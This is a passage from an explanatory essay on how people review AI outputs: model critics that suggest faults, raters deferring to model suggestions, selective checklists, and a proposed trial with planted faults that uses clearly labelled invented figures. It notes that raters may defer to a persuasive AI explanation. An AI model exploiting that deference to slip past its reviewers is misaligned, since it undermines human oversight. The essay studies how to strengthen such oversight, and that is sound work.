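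Dietz argues that asking people to correct a model's suggestions leads them to approve whatever it proposes. In her design, the model can't introduce a criterion of its own. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't report a trial with users, so its advantage over correcting a model's suggestions is still a prediction. The tool also can't find a fault that the expert never noticed. If the expert reads 20 outputs and a new fault first appears in the 21st, the model will keep checking only the old criteria.

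### A model suggests faults and people confirm them

A model can also look for faults, and people can then decide which are real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Some people wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Others looked for flaws in the summaries, alone or with up to eight critiques from a model.

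| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel flaws per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The critiques helped people find more real flaws without making their reports noticeably less reliable, and people took only slightly longer. But the increase in novel flaws found was within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic helps people find flaws somebody had in mind, but weak evidence that it helps them find others.

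OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than the unassisted contractors. They often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments, and added their own less often.

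McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, second raters gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had picked out. But they show that a critic can help choose what to review again, even though most of its objections didn't change the rating much.

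The critic model in *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave very helpful feedback more often than ChatGPT did at the time, but it also more often misjudged whether an answer was correct. Both models are now old, but evaluators still have to count false alarms separately from useful comments.

In *JuICE*, two more recent models marked errors alongside the native speakers, and people then checked every mark. They agreed with 84% to 93% of the models' marks, depending on the model, country and language, but with only 64% to 87% of the native speakers' marks. The models may have done better because they marked more surface errors, which are easy to confirm. The people checking may also have been too willing to accept a confident explanation. A project could test for this by mixing in false suggestions and counting how many its raters accept.

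*JuICE* also tested newer models as judges, and none found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Of the errors that involved missing cultural context, the six best judges found between 19% and 31%. The comforting reply's main fault is also an omission, so a model's suggestions should add to the rater's own reading, not replace it.

### When raters follow the model's list

A model's suggestions can narrow raters' attention just as a written checklist can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having raters.

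Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how model suggestions affect labeling with 410 people who labeled themes in recorded community conversations. Some saw a model's suggested labels and adopted many of them. When the researchers scored the model against the resulting labels, its measured performance rose significantly. People who saw suggestions generally felt more confident but didn't work faster, though some of their time may have gone to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

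How the model presents its help affects how accurately people judge claims. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and compared nine ways of showing people its work with giving them no help, using sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. People were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw only its search results and selected quotations. This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

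People who saw only the quotations did better than people without help when the fact-checker had reached the right answer, and no worse when it hadn't. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right, but worse than people without help when it was wrong.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. A project should therefore repeat the comparison periodically. In the five-step review, it is safest for the model to offer quotations without a verdict after the rater has written her own comments, though this combination is untested.

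### Using checklists selectively

Checklists take time, and some outputs may not need one. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those outputs for AI judges. Each judge compared the same pair of responses ten times without a checklist. Its inconsistency was the number of times it chose the less favored response, so a split of seven to three scored 3. The researchers applied a checklist only when this number reached a threshold, which they varied from 1 to 5.

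They tested eight judges with checklists produced in six ways, for 48 combinations. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of them when the judges compared pairs of responses, but in none when they scored single responses. No way of writing the checklist was best throughout, and six of the eight judges did worst on pairs without a checklist. These results support trying selective use on a particular task, but not dropping checklists in general.

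Some checklist items that reduced a judge's agreement with human scores looked reasonable and overlapped with criteria people had written. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that the human scores may have been inconsistent. If so, a project shouldn't delete an item just because it lowers agreement.

For human raters, the obvious version would add a checklist only when two open readings disagree. Nobody has tested this, and it has a serious flaw. If a response omits advice about unemployment benefits and both raters overlook the omission, they will agree and never see the checklist item that would have reminded them.

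Jain and colleagues' results show how large this problem can be. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. People then took over the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also saw the quotations. But only about 111 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were in those 280 sentences, and no person reviewed the sentences containing the other 125.

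A better rule would be to use the checklist on every output where a mistake could do serious harm, on every disputed output, and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows how many faults the rule misses.

### A trial with planted faults

A developer can test the combined review by planting faults in otherwise sound outputs. This proposed experiment would give all raters the same training and change only how they review, whereas the one proposed earlier would withhold one class of fault from raters' training.

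The developer randomly assigns raters to four groups:

- checklist only
- open comments only
- open comments followed by the checklist
- the checklist followed by open comments

The last two groups test whether the order matters. Every group reads the same outputs, some with one planted fault and some with none.

The unlisted faults might be harder to notice than the listed ones. To rule this out, the developer prepares two checklists. If there are six classes of fault, the first covers classes 1 to 3 and the second covers classes 4 to 6. Half of each checklist group gets the first version and half gets the second, so every class is listed for some raters and unlisted for others. The open group's reports show how easy each class is to find without a list.

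Scorers assess the reports as in the training experiment, and the developer publishes four results for each group:

- detection rate for listed faults = listed faults reported / listed faults planted
- detection rate for unlisted faults = unlisted faults reported / unlisted faults planted
- false-alarm rate = sound outputs wrongly flagged / all sound outputs
- average time per output, including the time reviewers spend on the reports

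A single accuracy figure could hide the most important difference, as it would have in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If a rater reports a real fault that nobody planted, the scorers should record it separately rather than count it as a false alarm.

### Which method finds the most

Suppose the trial gives these results, which are all invented. The two orders of the combined review do equally well, so the table shows them together.

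| | Checklist | Open | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed faults found | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Unlisted faults found | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Minutes per output | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The combined group finds slightly fewer listed faults than the checklist group because its raters get tired. If *u* is the share of faults that are unlisted, each method finds this share of all faults:

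- Checklist: 0.90 − 0.80*u*
- Open: 0.60 − 0.20*u*
- Combined: 0.85 − 0.45*u*

For 100 outputs with one fault each, the number of faults found is:

| Share of faults that are unlisted | Checklist | Open | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 60 | 85 |
| 10% | 82 | 58 | 80.5 |
| 20% | 74 | 56 | 76 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 26 | 44 | 49 |

The checklist wins until about 14% of the faults are unlisted, and the combined review wins after that.

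The answer changes if the project has a fixed number of hours and more outputs than its raters can read in that time. In 400 minutes, a checklist rater reads 100 outputs, an open rater about 67 and a combined rater 50. When half of the faults are unlisted, they find about 50, 33 and 31 faults respectively. The checklist finds the most faults until 75% of the faults are unlisted, and open review finds the most beyond that point. Combined review never finds the most.

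The combined review therefore suits a fixed set of important outputs, such as the test conversations before a release. For a large volume of routine outputs, it makes more sense to use the checklist alone on most of them and the combined review on a random sample.

Counting every fault found equally also favors the checklist. It gives the fiftieth example of a known fault, from which a developer learns very little, the same weight as the first example of an unknown one, which may change the checklist for every later output. However, the open and combined groups flag 15 of every 100 sound outputs, three times as many as the checklist group, and someone has to check those reports.

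The developer also can't know the true value of *u*, because it includes faults that nobody has found yet. A careful review of a random sample gives a minimum estimate.

### Planted faults and novel ones

Somebody had to think of every planted fault, so none of them is truly novel.

Planted faults also differ from those models produce naturally. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs people inserted into code were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in their comparison, partly because raters had already caught the natural bugs once. The people inserting bugs also tried to choose ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss.

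A trial also needs many faults to produce useful figures, and raters who keep finding them will become more watchful. In ordinary work, serious faults may be rare enough for raters to stop expecting them. Some faults, such as the growing number of goblins in replies from OpenAI's models, can't be planted in a single output.

A developer can use old records to approximate a test on novel faults. Suppose users reported a new kind of fault in June. The developer gives the May checklist, and outputs from May that contain the fault, to raters who haven't heard about it. The people who wrote that checklist didn't know about the fault, and a model produced it naturally. The method is still biased because it can only include faults that somebody eventually noticed.
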